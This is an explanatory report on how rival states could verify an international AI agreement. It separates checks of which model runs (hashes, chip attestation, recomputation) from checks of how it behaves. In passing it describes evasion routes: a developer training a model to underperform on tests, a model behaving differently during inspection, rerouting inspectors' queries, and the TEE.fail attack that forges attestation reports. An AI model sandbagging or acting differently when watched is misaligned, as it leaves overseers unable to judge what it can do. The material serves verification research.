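# Verifying which AI model is running and verifying how it behaves: what each can support in an international agreement

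## What are the two questions a verifier has to answer?

Verifying an agreement on AI means checking the claims that its parties make about their AI systems. This is most needed between rivals, because a state that limits its own AI while a rival does not may lose ground and still face the danger that prompted the limits. Each side therefore wants evidence that the other is complying. Serious research on how to produce such evidence began only in about 2023, and it draws many of its ideas from computer security and nuclear arms control.

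Suppose two states promise to deploy only AI models that have passed an agreed test of how much they help someone trying to make a biological weapon. One state submits a model, inspectors from the other state run the test, and the model passes. Three months later, the first state's data centres are handling millions of requests a day, and the inspectors need evidence to judge whether that state is still keeping its promise.

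Inspectors have to find out whether the model now handling requests is the one they tested, and what the test showed about it. Answering one question doesn't answer the other. A state could submit a harmless model for testing and deploy a stronger one, in which case the test result would be accurate but apply to a model nobody uses. Or the state could deploy the model it submitted, after a test too weak to reveal a dangerous ability, perhaps because the questions were too easy or because the developer had trained the model to underperform on them. Inspectors could then establish beyond doubt that the tested model is running and still not know that it has the dangerous ability.

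An identity claim is about which model produced given outputs or is loaded on given chips. A behaviour claim is about what a model can do, or does, over some range of inputs. They need different kinds of evidence because an identity claim concerns a particular machine at a particular time, while a behaviour claim covers more inputs than anyone could list. Language models read text as fragments of words, and a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 fragments can receive 10<sup>50</sup> different inputs that are just ten fragments long. A test of a few thousand questions samples almost none of them, so any conclusion about the rest is an inference from the sample.

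### The model and the two parties

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. Together with the program code, the weights determine the model's output for a given input. Developers set the weights by training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts them to bring the outputs closer to what the developer wants. Running the finished model on a new input is called inference, which happens each time someone asks a chatbot a question. The weights are stored in files that anyone with access can copy.

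Developers also change models after the main training. In fine-tuning, they train an existing model a little further on a smaller set of examples, at a small fraction of the original cost. This can teach the model a specialty, but it can also remove safeguards, such as a trained refusal to discuss pathogens. A model fine-tuned the day after the test has nearly the same weights as the tested model but may behave quite differently. Developers often update their models for innocent reasons, so the two states have to agree on how much change calls for a new test.

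The prover is the party that makes a claim about its AI systems, and the verifier is the party that checks the claim. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) took both terms from computer security in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. In an international agreement, the prover would usually be a government, which is responsible for the companies on its territory. The verifier could be another government or an international body.

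The prover that a verification scheme has to reckon with is a covert adversary, a term from cryptography for a party that will cheat only if it expects to get away with it. (A state willing to break the agreement in the open is a problem for enforcement, and inspection adds little there.) Some simple arithmetic shows what it takes to deter one. Let *G* be what the state gains from a violation that stays hidden, *L* what it loses if the violation comes to light, and *p* the probability that the verifier detects it. Cheating then has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*, which is positive only while

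*p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If a state would lose nine times as much from being caught cheating as it would gain from succeeding, a detection probability of 10 per cent is enough to remove the incentive. If it would lose only as much as it would gain, the probability has to be 50 per cent. A verifier can therefore deter cheating without being certain to detect it. But it needs a higher detection probability if the state sees a decisive advantage in AI, which makes *G* very high, or doubts that anyone would punish it, which makes *L* low.

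### Four things to verify

Even if the tested model is running and the test was sound, the state could be running a second, untested model somewhere else, so the verifier has to check for that as well. Baker and colleagues offer a framework that covers this question and the two from the example. It applies only to large-scale AI, which they define as development or deployment that uses thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. The prover begins by confidentially declaring what large computing clusters it owns and what it runs on them. The declarations would include weights, training code, and the data used in training and deployment.

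A declaration can fail because it is false, or because it accurately describes something the agreement forbids. It can also be incomplete if the state leaves out a whole cluster, or some of the work in a data centre the verifier knows about. The verifier has a subgoal for each of these possibilities.

| Subgoal | What the verifier has to establish | How the state in the example could violate it |
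|---|---|---|
| 1A | Declared models and outputs came about in the way the prover declared | It declares the tested model and runs another |
| 1B | Declared models, data and code have the required properties | It runs the model it declared, which has a dangerous ability |
| 2A | The declarations account for all large-scale use of known data centres | It runs an untested model on other chips in a known data centre |
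| 2B | No large undeclared clusters exist | It runs an untested model at a hidden site |

Identity claims belong mainly to subgoal 1A, which also covers how a model was trained and whether chips that the prover declares for other work, such as weather simulation, really do that work. Behaviour claims belong to 1B, which also covers properties of data and code, such as whether the training data contains prohibited biological sequences. A full identity claim is that the declared model, *and no other*, runs on these chips. Ruling out other models draws on 2A, because a verifier who has matched some outputs to the declared model still has to find out what the rest of the chips were doing.

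If all four claims are true, the state cannot have made large-scale use of AI that breaks the rules. In practice the verifier will be less than certain of each claim, and the doubts add up. If the four claims are independent and each is 90 per cent certain, the chance that all of them are true is only about 66 per cent.

A cheating state needs to get past only one subgoal, and a rational one will pick the subgoal where the verifier is least likely to notice. Baker and colleagues therefore conclude that a whole scheme detects violations about as well as its weakest part does, though they note an exception, since a state might split a violation into small pieces and spread them over several subgoals. Suppose a verifier would catch a violation of any of three subgoals with 95 per cent probability, but a violation of the fourth with only 20 per cent. A state trying to avoid detection would violate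 the fourth, so the verifier would have a 20 per cent chance of catching it. This is the practical reason for assessing identity and behaviour separately. Excellent proof of which model is running gives no protection if any developer can train a model to pass the behavioural test, and money spent on improving that proof would do more good elsewhere.

Baker and colleagues give several reasons why a verifier cannot rely only on putting questions to the other state's public AI services. The uses that worry a rival most, such as a disinformation operation or a campaign of cyberattacks, may never appear in a public product. A dishonest operator might also recognise the inspectors' questions by their wording or network address and route them to a better-behaved model. And if a model gives dangerous help, its answers alone may not show whether its safeguards were poor from the start or someone removed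 them by fine-tuning.

How much a verifier needs depends on the rule. If one state promises another remote access to a particular model, the recipient mostly wants to know that the answers come from that model and not a cheaper substitute, which is a question of identity. If the promise is access to the *best* model a developer has, the recipient must also know that the model outperforms all the developer's others. That requires tests of behaviour and some assurance that the developer has no better model hidden. A rule against deploying any model that poses unmanageable risks is the most demanding of the three, because it requires all four subgoals and a good way to measure risk.

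That last requirement lies outside the framework. A verifier can establish that a model scored below an agreed threshold even if nobody knows whether that threshold keeps people safe, and Baker and colleagues treat writing good rules as a separate, unsolved problem. They also point out that inspectors could have a perfect set of tests but be unable to run them confidentially, or be unaware of the hidden models that most need testing.

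Restricting verification to large-scale computing spares ordinary computer owners from inspection but leaves another gap. As Baker and colleagues acknowledge, a frontier model may not need to run at scale to be dangerous. The gap is likely to widen, because better chips and algorithms reduce the hardware needed for a given violation each year. Baker and colleagues therefore expect verification to give states time to understand new frontier capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

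The two broadest surveys give conditional grounds for hope that such a scheme could be built. Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually verify compliance through several independent layers of evidence, drawn from security features in the chips, devices attached to the chips, and people such as whistleblowers. They also warn that a determined state could probably get around the chip and device layers until research makes substantial progress. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) made deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still judged that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme they describe would need special-purpose verification hardware inside the data centres, plus a separate data centre that both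 sides have checked and trust to run confidential computations. These schemes are designs, and the case for them rests more on analysis of the obstacles than on trials against a capable cheat.

### What carries over from nuclear arms control

Arms inspectors have faced a version of the identity problem. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the longer-range SS-25. The same plant, at Votkinsk, had made both, and both travelled on trucks. American inspectors had to be sure that no SS-20 was hidden inside a slightly larger SS-25 (The Moscow Times, 2012). They could not always tell by looking, because the missiles had an identical first stage. Instead, they measured neutrons, which nuclear warheads emit and which pass through a missile's canister. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so the readings differed.

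Both governments restricted this measurement with rules. According to *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, inspectors used the detectors mainly on short-notice visits. A team had at most ten members and 24 hours. It wrote its report on site, the American and Soviet team chiefs both signed it, and each country kept a copy.

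Later work on warheads themselves comes closer to the distinction between identity and behaviour. In *Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Yan and Glaser (2015) pointed out that the US–Russian treaties of the time mostly verified missiles and bombers and counted warheads indirectly, whereas a limit on total warheads would require inspectors to examine individual ones. They reviewed two families of methods for doing this. In a template method, inspectors measure an object and compare the result with stored measurements of a reference object. In an attribute method, they measure the object alone and check whether it has an agreed property, such as more than a certain mass of plutonium. Both methods can use the same radiation reading, but a template method requires the parties to keep a trusted reference, while an attribute method requires them to agree in advance on a value and a permitted deviation.

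An identity claim about an AI model is like a template match, and a behaviour claim is like an attribute measurement. A template match shows only that an object is like the reference, so if the reference was a dummy, every object that matches it is a dummy too. Similarly, proof that a data centre is running the tested model shows that the test result applies to the model there, but any faults in the test still affect that result.

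Nuclear inspectors have also had to protect secrets while they check, since a detailed radiation reading can reveal a weapon's design. Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, built a template device called the Trusted Radiation Identification System, developed from equipment that the Pantex weapons plant in Texas has used since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium cores in their containers. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, observed that the device makes its identification with only 16 numbers, the counts of gamma rays in 16 energy bands. AI verification must also reveal little, because weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets and no state will hand them to a rival's inspectors. Baker and colleagues therefore propose equipment that takes in a lot of confidential data and outputs very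 little, perhaps only a pass or a fail.

The parallel does not extend to behaviour. Once inspectors knew which missile was in a canister, they knew what it could do, because engineers on both sides understood the range and payload of each type. Nobody can infer a model's abilities from its identity in that way. Inspectors also have nothing to measure from outside. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* points out that weights and code give no external sign of whether a model will escalate a conflict or carry out a launch order that its instructions told it to refuse. Unlike plutonium, which emits neutrons whether or not an inspector is present, a model may behave differently during an inspection, because its output depends on its input and an inspection is an unusual input.

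Physical measurement is still somewhat useful for the other subgoals. AI chips draw power, give off heat and fill large buildings, so a verifier can estimate how much computing a known site is doing and search for undeclared sites. Traditional arms-control methods are therefore more useful for detecting undeclared computing than for determining what a declared model will do.

### Where diplomacy stands

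No agreement between the leading AI powers yet requires any of this. Some of the pressure for one comes from the AI companies' own staff. On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow frontier AI development if that becomes necessary. It did not ask anyone to slow down now. The statement had 1,324 signatories, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported experts' view that the companies want an arrangement that can verify a slowdown and bind everyone at once,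 because a company that slows down alone falls behind less cautious rivals.

Governments have moved more cautiously. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis*. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

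The agenda touches on behaviour. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods would begin to answer the question of what a model can do, but they would not give either side a way to check which model the other deploys afterwards.

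Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, ed., 2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against the security risks of AI and for keeping AI under human control. The article mentions neither limits on models nor verification. On the same day, Trump spoke against global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

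Bessent afterwards described a more specific understanding, that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such a rule would be hard to verify even if inspectors had good answers to both of their questions, because it concerns how officers use a model. Neither the model's weights nor its test scores would show whether a person had approved a strike. The two presidents are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

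## Can hashes and chip certificates prove which model is loaded?

Inspectors who tested a model three months ago could check whether the same model is running today by comparing the two sets of weights. But the state will not show its weights to a rival, and the weights in use are in the memory of chips inside a building the state controls. Hashes let inspectors compare the weights without seeing them. The main proposal for checking what is in the chips' memory is attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software loaded on it.

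### Registering a model without revealing it

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, and even the slightest change gives an unrelated one. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello", whose computer encoding differs by a single bit, begins with 185f8db3.

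With a sound hash function, the only way to find a file with a given hash is to try files until one matches. Finding any two different files that share a hash is easier, but for a 256-bit hash the best general method takes about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts. A machine making a billion billion attempts a second would need about ten trillion years. A state therefore can't prepare a harmless model and a dangerous one with the same hash. If a deployed file has the same hash as the tested file, inspectors can treat the two as identical.

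Checking part of a frontier model against a single hash is awkward because the inspector has to process the whole file. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills a terabyte. Developers can avoid this by using a Merkle tree. They cut the file into pieces, for example a million pieces of one megabyte each, and hash each piece. Then they join the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until one hash, the root, is left. Changing any bit of the file changes the hash of its piece and every hash above it, including the root. A tree with a million pieces has 20 levels, so to prove that a piece belongs to the registered model, the developer hands over the piece and 20 other hashes, which total 640 bytes.

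A state can register a model by publishing the root as a commitment. From then on it can't swap in different weights and pretend that they were the registered ones. The hash gives nothing away about weights that a rival has never seen, but it doesn't hide weights that a rival can guess. If the state were secretly using a model that anyone can download, the rival could hash the public file and recognise it. The usual remedy is to mix a long random number *r* with the weights *W* before hashing, and to publish

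*C* = *H*(*r*, *W*).

The state keeps *r* secret until it has to open the commitment. A machine that both sides trust can then recompute the commitment from *r* and *W* and report only whether the result matches *C*.

Registration establishes which file the state committed to and when, but it doesn't show that the file is a working model. A state could commit to a terabyte of random numbers, and nobody else would know until someone opened the commitment and tried to run the file.

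### Why a mismatch means so little

Comparing hashes shows only whether two models are identical. This suits software that seldom changes, but developers often change their models, and a harmless change produces a mismatch just as a dangerous one does.

Changing the number format is a common cause. Developers often train a model in one format and run it in a more compact one to save memory. Even two formats of the same length store the same weight differently. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, 0.1 is rounded to about 0.10010 and stored as 0011110111001101. In FP16, an older 16-bit format, it is rounded to about 0.09998 and stored as 0010111001100110. Converting the model changes nearly every piece of the file, although the model may behave almost exactly as before.

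A registered hash can also fail to reveal an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains to adjust an existing model, often for a special task. One block of a large model might have 8,192 by 8,192 weights, or about 67 million, and a typical adapter for it would have about 262,000, or 0.4 per cent as many. Merging the adapter into the model changes the root hash. But if the developer keeps the adapter in a separate file and loads both, the original file still matches its registered hash, even though the model may behave quite differently. A registration therefore has to cover everything that the program loads.

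Changing one weight out of 500 billion would almost certainly make no noticeable difference to a model's behaviour, but it would still change the root hash. An inspector with access to the whole Merkle tree could see which pieces had changed, but this would be a poor guide to the effect on behaviour. A change of format alters every piece, while fine-tuning a few parts of a model might be enough to remove its refusals. So if a state updates its model every week, inspectors will see a mismatch every week, and they can't use the hashes to decide which updates call for a new test.

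A matching hash identifies a file on a disk, but it doesn't show that the chips are running that model. To run a model, software copies the weights into the chips' memory, usually splitting them among many chips and sometimes rearranging or converting them. A dishonest state could keep the registered file on a disk for inspectors to hash while running a different model. Having the state's computers hash their own memory wouldn't help, because the state could program them to return the registered hash. Inspectors need a measurement from a part of the machine that its owner cannot alter.

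### How attestation works

Of existing technologies, trusted execution environments (TEEs) come closest to proving which model is loaded. Chip makers developed them for customers who rent computers from a cloud company and don't want that company to read their data. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) explains that a TEE lets one company, such as Microsoft, run the chip and another, such as Intel, secure it, while the customer controls the data. The processor isolates the customer's program from the rest of the machine, even from administrators with full control of the operating system. It can also sign a statement that it ran the program the customer wanted.

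In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), Gu, Stephen and colleagues from IBM Research and Ohio State University pieced together how this works on NVIDIA's H100, the kind of graphics processing unit (GPU) that runs most large AI models. The process has four steps.

1. **Root key.** During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU and issues a certificate for it. A chain of five certificates connects the key that signs the GPU's reports to NVIDIA's own root certificate.
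2. **Measurement.** The GPU always starts from a small program that nobody can change after manufacture. Before each further piece of firmware runs, the chip checks NVIDIA's signature on it. The chip also takes hashes of firmware and security settings, known as measurements.
3. **Signed report.** On request, the GPU produces a report with 64 records, each containing the hash of a measured component, and signs it. The verifier can send a fresh random number for the GPU to include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
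4. **Comparison.** The verifier's software checks the certificates against its own copy of NVIDIA's root and asks an NVIDIA service whether any have been revoked. It then downloads the expected measurements from another NVIDIA service and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in an approved state.

The process depends heavily on the chip maker, which issues and revokes the certificates and supplies the reference values. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which proposes TEEs for a less contentious use, notes that the strength of the evidence depends on trust in the vendor's attestation infrastructure and on how up to date the reference values are.

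The GPU's report covers its firmware, driver and settings, but not the model's weights. A valid report therefore shows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU is running approved firmware in its protected mode, whichever model it holds. To show which model is loaded, the state would also need a loading program that hashes the weights, refuses any that don't match the registered commitment, and adds the result to a signed report. Inspectors could then conclude that a genuine processor ran this exact program. They would have to read its code to be sure that it accepts only the registered model, and to check whether it also accepts adapters.

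Baker and colleagues call the result a workload certificate. It could record that a particular model produced a particular text from a particular input, or that a developer trained a model with particular code and data. A limited, open-source version already exists. A chip that could start only with approved software might also be unable to skip or delete certificates, which would then account for all of its work. Baker and colleagues consider recognising a model's weights a major unsolved problem, because an operator might disguise a second model as ordinary data.

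Measurements also help only if someone knows what the measured software does. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives an example. Google publishes the start-up firmware for its protected cloud machines and signs the expected measurements, so a customer can confirm that the right firmware is running. But Google doesn't publish the source code, and outsiders can't rebuild the firmware to see what went into it. Some configuration data that the host machine supplies at start-up has no signed reference value, and researchers have shown that such data can give the host access to protected memory. A genuine report can therefore leave out information needed to judge whether the machine is secure.

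### Why the GPU depends on the CPU

An AI server contains ordinary processors (CPUs) as well as GPUs. The CPU runs the operating system and the serving program, and sends the weights, requests and commands to the GPU. Gu and colleagues explain that the protected mode on NVIDIA's H100 needs a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, which is a simulated computer inside a TEE. This virtual machine is built on Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or a similar AMD technology.

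The software that checks the GPU's report runs inside this virtual machine. If the report is acceptable, the virtual machine and the GPU encrypt the data passing between them with keys they have agreed on. This protects a customer from a cloud company that tries to read the data. But because the check runs inside the virtual machine, anyone who can fake the CPU's protected environment can also fake the check on the GPU.

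The protection inside the GPU relies on different assumptions. NVIDIA doesn't encrypt the H100's memory while it is in use, because it considers it highly impractical to open the chip package and probe the connections inside. That assumption is reasonable if the attacker is a dishonest cloud employee, but it may not hold for a government with its own chip laboratories and years to prepare.

Outsiders also have few ways to check the design, because much of it is secret. Gu and colleagues wrote a program that read all 4.2 million locations in the window through which a host computer controls an H100. With the protected mode on, 99.78 per cent returned zero, which suggests that NVIDIA's barrier works much as described. But 1,042 locations still returned other values, and NVIDIA has not documented what most of them do. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a set of slides by Gu, Valdez and colleagues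 for a 2026 conference, still lists the proprietary components as an obstacle to security analysis. A company renting a server may accept NVIDIA's word for what those locations do, but a rival government has much less reason to.

### The newest rack-scale systems

Verification is harder when a model is too large for one GPU. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a terabyte of weights needs at least 13 of them. When Gu and colleagues studied the protected mode, it supported only one GPU per virtual machine. They also reported that data sent between GPUs of that generation over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection, would stay unencrypted even once NVIDIA allowed several GPUs to work together in this mode.

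NVIDIA has since extended the technology. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, a list for customers who run programs in protected containers, includes multi-GPU modes for the H100, the H200 and the newer B200. The only CPUs on the list are from Intel and AMD. NVIDIA's own Grace and Vera processors, which the company puts in its largest systems, are not on it.

In January 2026 NVIDIA announced confidential computing for a whole rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). The rack combines 72 GPUs with NVIDIA's Vera CPUs. It encrypts data on the fast connections between them, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch*. This is an advance for verifying which model is loaded, because a rack can hold an entire frontier model. NVIDIA makes both the CPUs and the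 GPUs, so a verifier has fewer manufacturers to trust but depends more on NVIDIA.

Attesting a rack is harder than attesting a chip. In a June conference talk, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) listed the open problems, including proving that dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches form a single trusted system. Without this proof, an operator could pass along a valid report from a component elsewhere or substitute one component for another. Inspectors would then have genuine certificates that didn't all describe the machine in front of them.

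The protection also depends on which of the three deployment modes NVIDIA describes for its confidential computing is used. In the mode intended for AI laboratories with dedicated machines, the infrastructure's owner is shut out, but the laboratory's own host software and administrators remain trusted. Those administrators are among the people inspectors would need to check under an international agreement. The other two modes would suit inspectors better because they run the workload in a protected virtual machine or container, which keeps out even privileged host software.

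### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private firm published an attack called TEE.fail, which requires physical access to the server. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, a poster for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy) reports that hobbyists could build the equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000. Earlier researchers had estimated the cost of comparable equipment at around $170,000.

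Researchers extracted the secret keys behind attestation from fully updated Intel machines with Intel's highest trust rating. With those keys, they could sign false reports on any processor. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and passed NVIDIA's check while running GPU workloads without TEE protection. They used the same attack to extract other signing keys from the newest version of AMD's protection. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the key extraction took about 15 minutes, and a forged report full of nonsensical measurements passed at Intel's highest level of trust.

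In the opening example, a state could use such a forgery to run any model it liked while sending inspectors a valid report containing the registered hash. The inspectors would have to detect the cheating some other way, perhaps through cameras and seals on the servers, or from an employee who told them about it. They might also notice a single processor's identity appearing in reports from too many machines.

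The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory. This is only mildly reassuring for a treaty, because a state can buy the same processors and practise in private. The price of the equipment would not deter a government either. A covert adversary cares about the chance of detection, and attestation alone increases that chance very little once the keys are exposed.

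The makers do not dispute the results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon Scalable server processors and the Xeon 6 among the affected platforms, and repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. The Hacker News reported that AMD took the same position and planned no fix. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it could not correct the underlying weakness in existing processors with a microcode update, the usual way to repair a CPU after sale, so those processors will keep the flaw.

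The makers' position makes sense for cloud customers, who worry about hackers and rogue administrators and rely on the cloud company's guards to keep strangers away from the machines. Google's data centres, for example, have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. TEE.fail caused the most trouble for blockchain networks that let anyone join with a machine at home, because the person under suspicion had physical access to the machine. An international agreement has the same weakness, because the state being checked controls the guards at its own data centres.

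### Location checks and approved machines

Chuang and colleagues describe two remedies that some blockchain projects are already adopting. One is to verify the hardware's location, so that users accept reports only from machines in a secure cloud data centre. The other, stricter remedy is to accept reports only from a list of approved processors, each known to be in a physically secure place.

Intel has published a standard, Platform Ownership Endorsement, that could support both. The operator of a data centre signs a statement that it controls a particular processor, and a verifier can check this signature along with the attestation report. If someone resets the processor, it gets a new identity and the old endorsement no longer applies. The supporting tools had not shipped when the Ritual engineer described the scheme.

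Neither remedy would work unchanged in a treaty. A signed statement from the operator still requires trusting the prover, and proof that a server is in a government data centre doesn't help much if the government is the suspected cheat. An approved list would be more useful if the inspectors compiled it themselves. They could record the identity of each processor at installation, seal the servers, install cameras that both sides accept, and return without warning to check a random sample. They would then accept reports only from processors whose seals were intact. These measures would not help if someone had extracted a machine's keys before the inspectors arrived, so the list would have to begin with new hardware that the inspectors had followed from the factory.

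Such a scheme aims to reveal tampering and needn't make it impossible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 hardware mechanisms, argues that this is the right standard for a treaty. It draws a comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors work on the principle that a state should not be able to tamper without leaving evidence. The argument fits the covert adversary well, since a state that fears exposure will avoid breaking a seal even if it could get past the chip behind it. But the chip's certificate then depends on physical inspection, and much of the appeal of attestation was that it promised to reduce the need for inspectors on site.

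### One state's firms may make the chips

Even with perfect seals, it matters who designed the chip, and Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies. Schneier separates the party that runs a chip from the party that secures it. This works because Microsoft and Intel are separate businesses with separate interests, but a government may have power over both.

The Ritual engineer argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root key material for the processors they ship, so a government could compel them to hand over the keys for particular machines. In the United States, a national security letter can demand records from a company and forbid it to tell anyone, and the government issued over 11,000 of them in 2023. The engineer calls such a demand for keys speculative, but a verifier from a rival state can't rule it out. A government with a maker's root keys could also produce certificates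 for chips that don't exist.

The problem depends on who designs the chips and who inspects them.

| Arrangement | What could undermine the verifier's confidence | What could worry the prover |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese inspectors, American site, American-designed chips | The US government could obtain keys or false certificates from the maker, and controls access to the site | Little, as far as the chips are concerned |
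| American inspectors, Chinese site, American-designed chips | The operator could tamper with the machines | The chips could have hidden functions for spying or sabotage |
| American inspectors, Chinese site, Chinese-designed chips | The Chinese government could influence the maker, and controls access to the site | Little, as far as the chips are concerned |

An agreement that binds the United States and China needs inspections in both countries. If both use American-designed chips, Chinese inspectors in the United States will depend on a chipmaker that the US government could influence. If each country uses its own chips, each side's inspectors will depend on a chipmaker that the other government could influence. Choosing a supplier from either country therefore leaves at least one side with this problem.

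### Should rivals rely on the same chip?

Baker and colleagues still make built-in chip security the first of their six layers of verification, mainly because a chip has direct access to the code and data it is processing. Inspectors using power meters, network monitors and interviews have to infer what a chip did from the outside, which leaves room for mistakes and hidden cheating. If the security held, built-in features could eventually leave less doubt than any other layer. Companies also want these features for ordinary cybersecurity, so some versions are already common.

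The same report gives many reasons to doubt that the security will hold. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies. Experts told Baker and colleagues that AI chips would be easier to protect if they had a separate region dedicated to security, which they generally lack. Chip companies also have commercial reasons to favour speed. Hardware faults usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. There is some evidence on the other side, notably that iPhones, which users could easily unlock in the early 2010s, have become much harder to break.

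Baker and colleagues conclude that, without a major effort, built-in mechanisms will probably have unfixable design flaws that a cheat can exploit. They think such an effort might succeed over a longer period. It would include simple, open designs for the security parts, and methods for scanning a finished chip to check that its physical layout matches the published design. States could begin with other verification layers and add built-in mechanisms later.

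Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, prefer not to depend on that effort. They cite a survey by Ilhan and colleagues (2026), which found that no single technique for checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. The threats include malicious circuit designs bought from a third party, changes to the chemical treatment of the silicon, and swapping one piece of silicon for another inside the package. Nobody can patch these once the chip is in use. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so searching for a few altered ones is daunting even with the maker's full cooperation.

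Their alternative is to arrange the equipment so that neither side has to trust a processor that the other side relies on. Devices on the data centre's outside connections hash all the traffic, and the verifier receives only the hashes. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light and contains no processor, gives the prover an exact copy of what the verifier receives. The prover can recompute the hashes to confirm that no secrets went out with them. Each side can inspect a splitter far more thoroughly than a GPU. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, plus fairly modest parts costs.

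This avoids the problem of the shared chip but requires some other assumptions. Both sides still have to monitor the building to make sure that no connection bypasses the device. When placed at the outer connections, the device aims to stop the results of a hidden workload from leaving unnoticed, but it doesn't directly prevent the workload from running. Its hashes are commitments that prevent the prover from later changing its records of what went in and out, but someone still has to check that the declared model could have turned those inputs into those outputs.

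The two positions overlap. Cankaya and colleagues accept that chips with transparent designs and supply chains would add a useful extra defence, and Baker and colleagues turn to external devices because of the difficulties with chips. They disagree about how much effort should go into chips that both rivals could trust. The case for external devices is stronger for an agreement in the next few years, because the processors already installed have a known, permanent flaw and replacing them would be slow and expensive.

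Attestation is more promising between allies than between rivals such as the United States and China. An ally with remote access to a model may be willing to trust the chip maker and the operator's guards. If so, a signed report is already good evidence that no one has swapped the model, at least on hardware where the protected mode covers the whole model. Between the United States and China, the same report is better treated as one piece of evidence among several. It is still worth collecting because a cheat would have to tamper with hardware that inspectors may be watching.

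## Can re-running a sample of outputs prove which model made them?

A chip's certificate proves little if someone has extracted the chip's keys. Recomputation works even if nobody trusts the chips that did the original work. The verifier takes an input and its output from the data centre's records, runs the declared model on the same input, and compares the new output with the recorded one. If the state used a different model, the two outputs will usually differ.

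The state won't let its weights or its users' conversations leave the building, so the second run has to happen inside. Large models often give slightly different answers when run twice on the same input, so the verifier must also be able to tell this variation from a change of model.

### From the network cable to the secure room

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, June 2026) describes how two rival states could carry out such checks from start to finish. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, and nobody has yet built the whole system. The system would fit around AI chips that states already own, and a check would go as follows.

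1. Devices called network taps hash everything that passes between a group of AI servers and the outside world, including users' requests and the model's answers.
2. The verifier receives only the hashes. The prover stores the full traffic and writes an index of what each stretch contains.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link into a secure room inside the prover's data centre.
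4. The prover supplies the traffic behind those hashes, along with the weights and settings that it says it used. Computers in the room hash the traffic again to confirm that it is what the taps recorded.
5. The same computers run the declared model on the recorded input and compare the result with the recorded output. They also check that the agreement allows this model.
6. If the computers agree with one another, they release a very short result. When everything is in order, this is just the list of hashes that passed.

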